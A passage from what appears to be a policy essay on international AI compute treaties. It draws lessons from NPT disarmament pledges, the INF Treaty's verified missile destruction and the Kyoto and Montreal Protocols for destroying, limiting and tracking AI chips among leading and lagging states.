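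The cuts also did little for the states without nuclear weapons, because a country with 5,000 warheads has much the same advantage over Brazil as one with 30,000. Washington and Moscow's position relative to China, Britain and France changed more, because those three had far fewer warheads to begin with. Scrapping tens of thousands of warheads was still a sacrifice for the two leaders, at least in money and effort.

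Christopher Ford, who represented the United States on non-proliferation under George W. Bush, makes the legal part of the defence in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He argues that Article VI obliges the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith, but not to succeed. The wording supports him, since the drafters could have required the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm by a certain year. His reading is also more practical, because no government can guarantee that its rivals will sign, and a duty to reach agreement would make each responsible for the others' stubbornness.

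The International Court of Justice took a different view in July 1996, when its advisory opinion found unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament", as quoted in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Preparatory Committee, New York* (2002). The judges said this was an obligation to achieve a precise result. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the UN General Assembly had asked whether states could lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, not what Article VI meant. Critics such as Ford can therefore treat the passage as an aside.

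The 2000 undertaking is harder for Ford's side to explain. In it, the nuclear-weapon states agreed to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals, "to which all States Parties are committed under Article VI", and they repeated this in 2010. Even if a conference document is a political statement and not a treaty, it is odd for the five states to describe Article VI this way and later argue that it commits them only to talks.

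The dispute has mattered less since New START expired, because the five now struggle to meet even Ford's standard. A duty to pursue negotiations does not require success, but it must require some attempt. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, says that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. The United States could answer that it has proposed talks, and Russia that it has offered to keep the old limits. No outside body has the authority to decide whether either offer is in good faith.

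### What the broken pledges cost

After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was "simply wrong" to assume that non-proliferation obligations would hold if the disarmament obligations did not. If she is right, a leading state has a selfish reason to keep its pledges, because breaking them could eventually lead other countries to abandon their own obligations.

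So far most states without nuclear weapons have kept their pledge not to acquire them. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes that in 1968 people feared dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons within a generation, and that the number of nuclear-armed states never reached 30 or 40. North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and its reasons had little to do with the thirteen steps.

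Jeffrey Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) distinguishes several ways in which disarmament by some states might affect the behaviour of others, and concludes that there is probably an effect, but a modest one. This seems about right, because a government deciding whether to build a bomb will think first about its neighbours, its allies and the risk of sanctions, and only later about whether Washington has ratified the test ban.

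The modest effect is easier to see in what states without nuclear weapons refuse to do next. After 1997 the IAEA offered an "additional protocol" that gives its inspectors wider access, and the nuclear-weapon states wanted everyone to adopt it. Brazil has declined. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, it ruled out new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. In 2013 Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting because a promised conference on a Middle East zone had not been held. That promise had helped secure the 1995 and 2010 agreements. Egypt complained that the parties kept agreeing on outcomes that nobody carried out, yet expected it to honour the concessions it had made in return. It later came back and has remained a party without nuclear weapons.

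Other governments pursued a ban without the five nuclear-weapon states. In 2014, 155 states signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and by early 2015 more than 60 had endorsed an Austrian pledge to seek their prohibition. This led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty may embarrass the five, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and it has not led to the removal of any warheads.

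The great powers faced few consequences for breaking their pledges, mainly because retaliation would have hurt the countries that retaliated. Most non-nuclear states get more security from their neighbours' promises than from the great powers'. If Brazil left the NPT to protest against American missile policy, Argentina might reconsider its own position, and Brazil would be worse off. A state that fears dangerous AI would face a similar problem. It could threaten to leave a treaty because the leading AI states had broken their word, but leaving would make dangerous AI more likely.

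### Why the pledges were easy to break

Most of the pledges had no dates. Gandenberger and colleagues report that in 2010 the nuclear-weapon states refused any concrete or time-bound measure that would have required negotiations to eliminate their weapons. The test ban suggests that a deadline helps, but the five-year target for a fissile material treaty failed completely because any member of the Geneva conference could block the talks. A pledge to dismantle a certain number of warheads by a certain year would have been safer, because each state could carry it out without any other state's agreement.

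The other parties also could not check what the five nuclear-weapon states were doing. Article III requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states have since let the IAEA into some civilian sites, but they choose which ones. American and Russian inspectors verified each other's cuts under separate treaties, and under the INF Treaty they watched the destruction of whole classes of missiles. Brazil and Egypt had no inspectors there and had to rely on what the United States and Russia chose to publish. China had no official figure for its arsenal from which to measure a reduction.

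Penalties are just as unequal. A state without nuclear weapons that breaks the rules may face sanctions from the UN Security Council. The five nuclear-weapon states are the council's permanent members, and each can veto any measure against itself. Legal action has not corrected this imbalance. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and in 2016 the court dismissed those three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

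The biggest mistake was probably the timing of the 1995 bargain. The states without nuclear weapons agreed immediately to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently, in return for promises about the future. Some of them had proposed successive 25-year periods. Under that plan, the majority could have withheld its consent at the first renewal in 2020, when the test ban was still not in force, the ABM Treaty was gone and there was no fissile material treaty.

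A renewal conference in 2020 might not have refused to extend the NPT, because ending it would have frightened Egypt and Brazil at least as much as the United States. States have stayed in the treaty for the same reason. But the conference could have extended the treaty for five years instead of 25 and asked for the test ban to be ratified before the next vote. A threat to renew for a shorter time is believable because the countries making it can accept the consequences of carrying it out.

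## The INF Treaty and the verified destruction of AI chips

The nuclear disarmament pledges set few dates and gave most states no way to check compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was stronger in both respects and is the closest precedent for a verified drawdown. Signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1, 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

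### Why the side with more missiles cut more

In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, accurate missile with three warheads. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from December 1983 and an offer of talks to limit such weapons. Each side was reacting to the other. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* notes that Moscow decided on the SS-20 while Western governments were already discussing new nuclear forces of their own.

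In November 1981, before any of the new American missiles had arrived in Europe, Reagan proposed that both countries give up the whole class of intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, counting British and French forces toward the Western total, and walked out of the talks in 1983. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the entire class only in July 1987, after American missiles had gone to West Germany, Italy and Britain.

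Geography helps to explain why Gorbachev accepted the larger cut. The SS-20 could hit Western Europe and most of Asia, but nothing in the United States except Alaska. The American Pershing II, based in West Germany, could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Moscow therefore removed a direct threat to the Soviet Union by giving up missiles that mainly threatened America's allies. Gorbachev also wanted to go further than this treaty. In declassified records of the 1987 talks published by the National Security Archive (2019), most of the boldest proposals for deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side.

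Both countries kept their longer-range missiles and those launched from ships and aircraft. But the Soviet Union, which had more of the missiles covered by the treaty, gave up more, partly because the United States had built missiles that the Soviets wanted removed. Among the invented countries, Belmar might one day be able to offer Arden a similar trade. Corin has few chips and no large models, so it could offer little except its consent.

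### How the two sides removed the missiles

The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile and launcher in the class as of November 1, 1987, with site diagrams and the coordinates of each base. The American list included 101 cruise missiles at Greenham Common in England and 108 at Comiso in Sicily. Each side had to update its figures when the treaty took effect in June 1988 and every six months afterwards.

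Each side could then carry out baseline inspections. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, it could visit the other's declared bases and support sites, except the missile factories, and compare what was there with the list. Until they destroyed the missiles, the two countries had to keep them at declared places or in transit between those places, and each transit could last no more than 25 days.

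Article IV required both sides to cut to an equal level before reaching zero. After 29 months, neither side's intermediate-range missiles, deployed and stored, could carry more than 200 warheads in total. The Soviet Union began with about 2,100 warheads, counting three for each SS-20 and one for each older missile, and the United States began with about 690. To reach the limit, the Soviet Union had to cut about 90 per cent and the United States about 70 per cent. Belmar would want the same kind of schedule in a phase-out of training chips.

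The treaty's elimination protocol, available online from the Federation of American Scientists as *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, prescribes how to destroy each type of missile system. Crews could blow up an SS-20 inside its launch canister or burn its stages. They had to crush the front section, and cut the launch mechanism in two at a point that was not an assembly joint so that nobody could bolt it back together. They also had to saw at least 78 centimetres off the back of the launch vehicle. Just before the destruction, an inspector from the other country recorded the type and number of missiles, and could look inside the canisters. Afterwards, representatives of both countries signed a written confirmation.

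Between 1988 and 1991, the United States sent 129 teams of inspectors to watch Soviet eliminations, and they observed every one. American inspectors carried out more than 400 inspections of all kinds in that period, and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Both countries destroyed their declared shorter-range missiles before the deadline of November 30, 1989. The United States finished in July and the Soviet Union in October, according to a fact sheet on the federation's site.

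Article VI banned production and flight tests from the first day. To check this, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union was still assembling a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from the SS-20. They X-rayed rail cars to check which missile was inside, but a dispute over the equipment delayed its regular use until the end of March 1990. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the Pershing II. The Federation of American Scientists describes the Magna plant as the only American defence plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection.

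Many of the missiles were in allied countries that had not signed the treaty, so Washington and Moscow needed those countries' consent to the inspections there, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains. West Germany also promised to scrap 72 missiles of its own, but those were outside the treaty and the treaty's inspectors did not verify their destruction. A treaty on AI chips would raise a similar issue wherever American companies have data centres abroad, because the host country could refuse to let Chinese inspectors in even if it did not own the chips.

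### What the treaty left intact

The elimination protocol allowed each side to remove a missile's nuclear warhead device and guidance parts before delivering the missile for destruction. The treaty therefore eliminated missiles without requiring either country to destroy any nuclear explosives.

Some of the American warheads remained in storage for decades. Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the United States had about 400 W84 warheads for its ground-launched cruise missiles. The treaty eliminated the missiles, but the warheads were stored, and about 380 were still awaiting dismantlement or reuse when workers in Texas began taking them apart. In October 2018, with the treaty about to end, former officials suggested that the W84 could arm a new missile (Leone, 2018, *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say*).

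The two countries also kept the knowledge of how to build such missiles and went on making similar ones for ships and aircraft. On August 18, 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned. Rebuilding a deployed force would have taken much longer, but so early a test shows how short reconstitution time can be when a state keeps closely related technology.

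### How the treaty ended

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years. Monitoring at both factories stopped on May 31, 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the American agency responsible for it. The United States first accused Russia of violating the ban in July 2014, after 13 years without routine inspections. Russia denied it. Even if the inspections had continued, they might have missed a new missile because they covered only declared sites.

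President Trump announced on October 20, 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, and the treaty ended six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Trump also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the missiles that the United States could not.

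The treaty was an excellent deal for China. Beijing accepted no limits, while Moscow scrapped missiles that could reach most of Asia and Washington gave up a class of weapon that it might have based near China. This kind of restraint easily passes the position test, but the leaders may resent it as the follower catches up. Washington formally cited the Russian violation when it left, so it is hard to know how much the Chinese missiles mattered. Still, Washington's complaint about those missiles is a warning to any lagging state that hopes the leaders will destroy chips while it keeps buying them.

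Even so, the treaty lasted 31 years, much longer than the American commitment to the thirteen steps of 2000. A latecomer in AI could build a great deal in that time.

### A destruction protocol for chips

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bars members from destroying AI chips without supervision. The technical agency approves the method and receives a destruction certificate. Broken and surplus chips count as working until the agency receives that certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. The rule is presumably meant to stop owners from writing off chips that they secretly keep. The draft leaves the details to a future annex, which could draw on the INF procedure.

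Declaration would be the easiest step to copy, since the MIRI register already covers locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Counting would be harder, because Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier chips is about 7,500 times the number of missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty. But inspectors could check a sample. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips and 1 per cent were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

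Sampling tests only what an owner has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and concentrating on large sites, identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The INF Treaty had a similar weakness, because its inspectors could visit only current and former declared sites, and each country relied on its satellites and spies to monitor everywhere else. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start.

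Tags would help inspectors confirm that the chips being destroyed are the ones they counted. Without tags, an owner might send old or broken chips to the shredder and keep the good ones. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number, attach seals that show tampering, and check the seals again when the chips arrive for destruction. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear sites. Inspectors could also switch on a random sample of chips before destruction to make sure they worked.

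Destruction should include the parts that are hardest to replace. An AI chip is packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. If owners could remove the memory first, as the United States and the Soviet Union removed warheads before destroying their missiles, they would keep one of the scarcest components. Grinding up the whole package would prevent that. The INF Treaty also required the demolition of fixed missile shelters, whose wrecked foundations had to stay visible to satellites for up to six months. A data centre's cooling equipment and grid connection are the equivalents of those shelters. If they remained, the owner could install new chips as soon as it could buy them.

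Officials from both sides could then sign a certificate listing the serial numbers, as INF inspectors signed for each missile. Under the MIRI draft, the certificate would go to the technical agency, which must share everything it learns with the United States and China but has no such duty to other states. A lagging state such as India or Brazil would therefore want more, and could ask for copies or for the right to send an observer.

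Monitoring chip factories would require more access than inspectors had at Votkinsk, where they stayed outside the buildings and could tell one missile from another by size, weight and X-ray. A chip's purpose is harder to determine from outside, so Scher and colleagues propose following each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and halting production at any plant where this is impossible. Few plants would need inspectors, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips depend on a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support.

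Taiwan's status adds a difficulty because China claims the island and would be unlikely to accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement in which Taiwan, though outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They nevertheless decided against requiring destruction. They accept that without the chips a violator would need longer to build superintelligence, because making new ones is slow and hard to hide. But they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so they doubt that the extra time justifies giving up the chips' safe uses. This is reasonable if the inspections last. A lagging state might still prefer destruction, because a leading state that expelled the inspectors could return monitored chips to training almost at once.

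### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The INF Treaty banned every missile it covered, which made violations easy to recognise. After the deadline of June 1, 1991, a single SS-20 left in the Soviet Union, or later in Russia, would have been a breach. If a chip treaty required the United States to destroy half its stock, finding an American chip would prove a violation only if the chip lacked a valid tag or pushed the total over the limit.

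A partial cut also lets the owner choose what to give up. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. If a company would have retired a fifth of its chips this year anyway, it could meet a 10 per cent target entirely with old ones and lose little. Counting in H100-equivalents would help, because it gives less credit for a weak chip than for a strong one. But to pass the sacrifice test, a treaty would still have to exclude chips due for retirement.

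Unlike the missiles, which belonged to governments, most AI chips belong to companies. Scher and colleagues note that the US government must pay appropriate compensation when it takes private property for public purposes. They were discussing moving chips into monitored sites, and destroying them would cost far more. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a million H100s would have cost around $31 billion. Used chips would be worth less, though owners might also claim for lost business. The government could avoid much of this cost by making companies retire chips gradually, but that would be slower.

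When the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20 missiles under the INF Treaty, no civilians lost a service. AI chips are different because the same chips that train models also run them for hospitals, programmers and schools, including many in countries that own few chips. A large cut in the number of American chips could make those services slower or more expensive in India. A treaty could reduce this effect by starting with chips that companies use only for training.

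Model weights and expertise would survive even the destruction of every training chip in the United States. OpenAI could keep copies of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary disks, much as the United States kept its W84 warheads in storage. The engineers who trained it would know how to train the next model if they got enough chips again. The leader's hardware advantage over a close follower would shrink, but it would still have more experience.

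### How long destruction would last

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the factories. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is C and has been doubling every d months. At that rate of growth, manufacturers are adding C × ln 2 ÷ d each month, or about 0.69C/d. A treaty then destroys half the stock, and production stays flat. The time needed to replace what was lost is

(C/2) ÷ (0.69C/d) ≈ 0.72d.

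The formula doesn't account for chips wearing out, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. But if production kept growing at its old rate, manufacturers would replace the lost half sooner, in about 0.58d, because the stock would have grown by half in that time without the cut.

| Doubling time before the cut | Flat production | Production keeps growing | Production falls by 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
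| 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 4.2 years |
| 9 months | 6.5 months | 5 months | 5.4 years |
| 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 7.2 years |
| 24 months | 17 months | 14 months | 14.4 years |

Nobody has an exact count of the stock, but it seems realistic to assume that in 2026 it doubles every seven months to a year. At that rate, destroying half the stock, the largest cut anyone could plausibly negotiate, would be undone in five to nine months if factories kept working at the same pace. For example, if the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper were all identical and their number doubled yearly, factories would be making almost 1.2 million a month. If inspectors certified the destruction of 10.1 million chips, factories would replace them in under nine months.

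The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem by banning production of the missiles when they began destroying them. A total ban on chip production would also stop ordinary data centres from replacing worn-out hardware, but a tight limit would be enough. If owners could replace old chips and the remaining stock could grow by 5 per cent a year, rebuilding the destroyed half would take about 14 years.

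Destroying chips without limiting production could still change states' relative positions for a while. Imagine that Arden has a million chips and Belmar 100,000, and each has been doubling its stock every year. If Arden alone destroys half its chips, its lead falls from ten to one to five to one. If both then keep buying at their old monthly rates, Arden is back to a million after nearly nine months, when Belmar has about 150,000. Arden's lead is then about 6.7 to one and still growing. Belmar is still in a better relative position than before the destruction, but Arden can again train any model it could have trained before, so the safety benefit is gone.

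The production limit that would stop states from replacing the chips they destroyed could also keep Belmar at 100,000 chips. The INF Treaty avoided this problem because it allowed both sides the same number, zero. A chip treaty would need a rule about who may buy new chips. For example, once Arden had come down to 500,000, the treaty could limit it to replacing worn-out chips and allow 100,000 additional chips a year, all reserved for states below 500,000. If Belmar could afford all of them, it would catch up with Arden in four years. Corin would also want some, and every chip it received would delay Belmar.

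## The Kyoto Protocol: limits that bound only the richer states

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate agreement adopted in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of only the richer states. This was a simpler way to deal with latecomers than a quota on new chips would be, and it makes the protocol the closest precedent for a treaty that caps only the leading AI states. Every state that stayed in the protocol met its limit, but the United States never joined, and some emissions probably moved to countries without limits.

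### Who had limits, and why

In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), governments agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities", with developed countries taking the lead. The reasons given in the preamble were that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share of the total would grow as they met their needs.

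Under Article 4 of the UN climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their much looser duties depends on whether developed countries supply money and technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explicitly link other states' duties to what the nuclear-weapon states do.

Annex I of the convention lists the developed countries, which were mostly the members of the OECD, a club of rich economies, plus Russia, Ukraine and other countries of the former Soviet bloc. The Kyoto Protocol then set emissions targets for these countries. UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, from the UN's climate secretariat, describes binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. The United States was to cut by 7 per cent and Japan by 6, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Australia could emit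 8 per cent more. Each target was a percentage of the country's own past emissions, a form of grandfathering within the group. China, India and Brazil had no targets.

A country that emitted more than its target could buy spare allowances from countries that emitted less than theirs, or pay for projects that reduced emissions in countries without targets. Those projects brought developing countries some investment, but the protocol didn't guarantee any of them a fixed amount.

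### What the exemption cost in Washington and Ottawa

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any agreement that would limit developed countries' emissions without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, summarise the American argument that ratifying the protocol without "meaningful" participation by developing countries would put the United States at an unfair competitive disadvantage.

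The American refusal gave Russia a great deal of leverage. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* required ratification by 55 parties to take effect, including developed countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the total could reach 55 per cent only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. A similar rule based on computing capacity would give Washington a veto. If the United States has 74 per cent of the world's capacity, as the White House report claims, the rest of the world could not meet a threshold higher than 26 per cent.

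Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but they rose instead. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice, and its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying in would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' allowances.

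Canada and the United States both emitted more than their targets allowed, and neither ended up with a limit. The protocol therefore fails the durability test where the sacrifice would have been among the largest.

### Real cuts and "hot air"

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used final emissions data to check whether the 36 countries that took full part had met their targets. Nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, had emitted slightly more than their targets allowed, but they made up the difference through trading, so all 36 complied. Together, the 36 beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

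Most of this apparent success came from the collapse of the Soviet economy. Victor and colleagues (2001) explain that Russia and Ukraine only had to freeze their emissions. Because their industries had already shrunk, the freeze gave them a large surplus of allowances, which critics called "hot air".

Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, measured the hot air as the fall in the former Soviet bloc's emissions between the base year (usually 1990) and 1997. It came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or 18.5 per cent of the base-year emissions of all 36 countries in the group. Together the 36 had promised to cut emissions by 4 per cent and reported a cut of 24 per cent, so about three-quarters of the reported cut had taken place before any country signed the protocol.

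Morel and Shishlov calculate that if the target had excluded the hot air, the group would still have come within 32 million tonnes a year of meeting it, even before counting forests and other land use. If the United States and Canada had also taken part, the shortfall would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes. Requiring substantially deeper cuts would therefore have taken both North American participation and a stricter target for the former Soviet bloc.

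The negotiators knew about the hot air in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it. Those purchases would have paid Russia to join and made the American target cheaper to meet, but the United States then withdrew. In *Empty targets* (2019), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch counted 14.1 billion allowances still available from the first period and warned that states might use them to meet later targets without cutting emissions.

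It is harder to say how much of the remaining cut the protocol caused. Michael Grubb of University College London thinks it had a substantial effect. Emissions in the European Union and Japan were at least 20 per cent lower than in central projections made after 1997, and compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. But those projections could not have accounted for the financial crisis, and Morel and Shishlov find that developed countries' emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009. They also point to the growth of services, a switch from oil to gas and the outsourcing of production. The low cost is encouraging for anyone who wants leading states to accept limits first, but it also suggests that the sacrifice was modest.

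### Emissions that moved abroad

A limit on emissions can make steel or cement more expensive to produce, and production may then move to a country without one. Economists call the resulting shift in emissions carbon leakage, and usually measure it as the rise in emissions in unbound countries divided by the cut in bound ones. In most of the simulations that Aichele and Felbermayr review, this ratio is between 5 and 40 per cent. In one it reaches 130 per cent, which would mean that the limits increased the world's emissions.

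Aichele and Felbermayr calculated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods that 40 countries traded in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, including emissions from suppliers such as the power stations that serve a steelworks. They then compared how the carbon in trade between the same two countries changed when one of them took on a Kyoto target and the other did not. They also controlled for anything that affected a particular country in a particular year, because a country with environmentally minded voters might both ratify the protocol and change its imports for reasons other than its Kyoto target.

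They found that a country with a target imported about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without one than it otherwise would have. Those imports were also about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, but textiles seemed unaffected. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, a later study, attributes three-quarters of the leakage to metals, machinery and transport equipment.

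A companion paper, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), examines whether targets reduced a country's carbon footprint, meaning all emissions caused by what its residents consume and invest in, wherever the goods come from. To separate the effect of a target from other differences between countries that accepted one and those that did not, the paper uses membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that joined the court were more likely to accept Kyoto targets, but joining should not directly change their emissions. By this method, a target reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, left the footprint unchanged and raised the ratio of imported to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. The paper concludes that the protocol had "at best no effect" on the world's emissions.

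That conclusion is probably too strong. The data end in 2007, so both papers measure how countries behaved after ratifying but before the Kyoto limits began to apply in 2008. Most of the countries studied ratified in 2002, China's first year in the World Trade Organization, when its exports were about to grow very fast with or without Kyoto. The trade paper controls for events in each country and is more convincing on this point than the footprint paper, which assumes that the court has no other connection with emissions. Some leakage seems likely, but it may not have cancelled all the domestic cuts.

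### A list that aged

China never had a Kyoto limit, although its share of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels grew from roughly a tenth in 1990 to more than a quarter by 2012. It overtook the United States in about 2006. Singapore and Qatar were also exempt, even though they were richer than many of the states with targets. The exemption still made sense for India, since the footprint paper puts its emissions in 1995 at 0.88 tonnes a person, against 19.65 in the United States.

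The protocol had no automatic way to move a state between groups; a country had to consent before it was added to the group with targets, and few asked to join. Morel and Shishlov calculate that the countries which originally accepted targets produced 39 per cent of the world's emissions in 2010. Without the United States and Canada, which dropped out, the share was 24 per cent, so about three-quarters of emissions had no limit even if every remaining country complied. Japan and Russia then declined new targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

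The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the fixed division. Every party has to submit a climate plan and update it, though developed countries are still supposed to lead. This brought in both China and the United States, but each state chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper on how an AI treaty should end. The United States has given notice of withdrawal twice.

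### How the Montreal Protocol treated latecomers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a treaty can require more of rich states at first without permanently exempting the others. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. The parties later agreed to end CFC use, with a few exceptions, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

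In 1990 the parties also agreed that developed countries would pay into a new fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. A vote needs a majority in both groups, so neither can decide alone how to spend the money. China and India had stayed out, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

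Parties agreed to stop buying the controlled chemicals from states that stayed out, and later to stop selling to them. A country that kept making refrigerators with CFCs for export would lose much of its market.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Which states could wait | All states without a target | Developing countries with low use per person |
| What they had to do later | Nothing specified | End CFC use by 2010 |
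| What they received | Investment in projects that richer countries chose | Money from a fund with equal representation |
| What staying out cost | No trade penalty | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals |

Finke counts 197 states that ratified the Montreal Protocol and none that withdrew. Comparing the two protocols is somewhat unfair to Kyoto, because few companies made CFCs and they soon found substitutes, whereas in 1997 nearly every economy ran on fossil fuels. AI resembles ozone in that very few factories make advanced chips, but it resembles climate in that a company that wants to build a frontier model has no obvious substitute for a large training run.

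### What an Annex I for AI would list

Finke imagines China and the members of NATO signing an agreement to cap training compute, while some less capable states remain outside it. He chose these signatories for illustration. NATO membership would be a poor basis for a permanent list because it would include Albania, which trains no frontier models, and exclude Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates.

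A list based on capability would start with the United States and China. It would remove much of the objection behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution, since China, the large competitor that Kyoto exempted, would have the same limit as the United States. But it would not address China's wish to catch up, and it would soon need a rule for adding other states.

Suppose a treaty bars listed states from training models with more than 10^25 operations, and adds a state to the list once one of its developers passes that figure. Each unlisted state could exceed the limit once and keep the resulting model. To prevent this, the treaty would have to list states by how many chips they have, before the run. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s, costing around $31 million at MIRI's 2025 price, would reach 10^25 operations in about four months. The list would therefore need to include nearly every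 country with a substantial AI data centre. With a limit of 10^27, a run of the same length would take 100,000 H100s, costing about $3 billion, and the list could be short.

Kyoto suggests that limits should apply automatically once an exempt state meets a set test, because a state about to lose its exemption has little reason to agree to the change. The test should use the state's total number of chips. The Montreal Protocol's per-person measure suited a rule meant to be fair, but India could have very few chips per person and still have enough for a dangerous training run.

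Leaving the list should take longer than joining it. A state could sell its chips and fall below the line, but it would keep its model weights and engineers, and might rent the same chips back. The treaty could require inspections to show that a state has stayed below the line for several years before lifting its limits.

Finke recommends letting any signatory withdraw from the treaty with four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the treaty that was far behind, but acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and he wants the signatories to have time to stay ahead. This clause would largely cancel Corin's exemption. Corin could train freely while it was too weak to matter, but the leaders could resume their own training as it came close to them.

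### Training that moves abroad

In AI, leakage would mean that training moves to states that the treaty doesn't limit. Arden's companies could rent chips in Corin or open a subsidiary there, or their engineers could leave for a local competitor. Training can move faster than steelmaking, because a run can start abroad as soon as enough chips are free, while a steelworks takes years to replace. A company could then bring the weights home over the internet and use them there, unless the treaty also restricted the use of models trained elsewhere.

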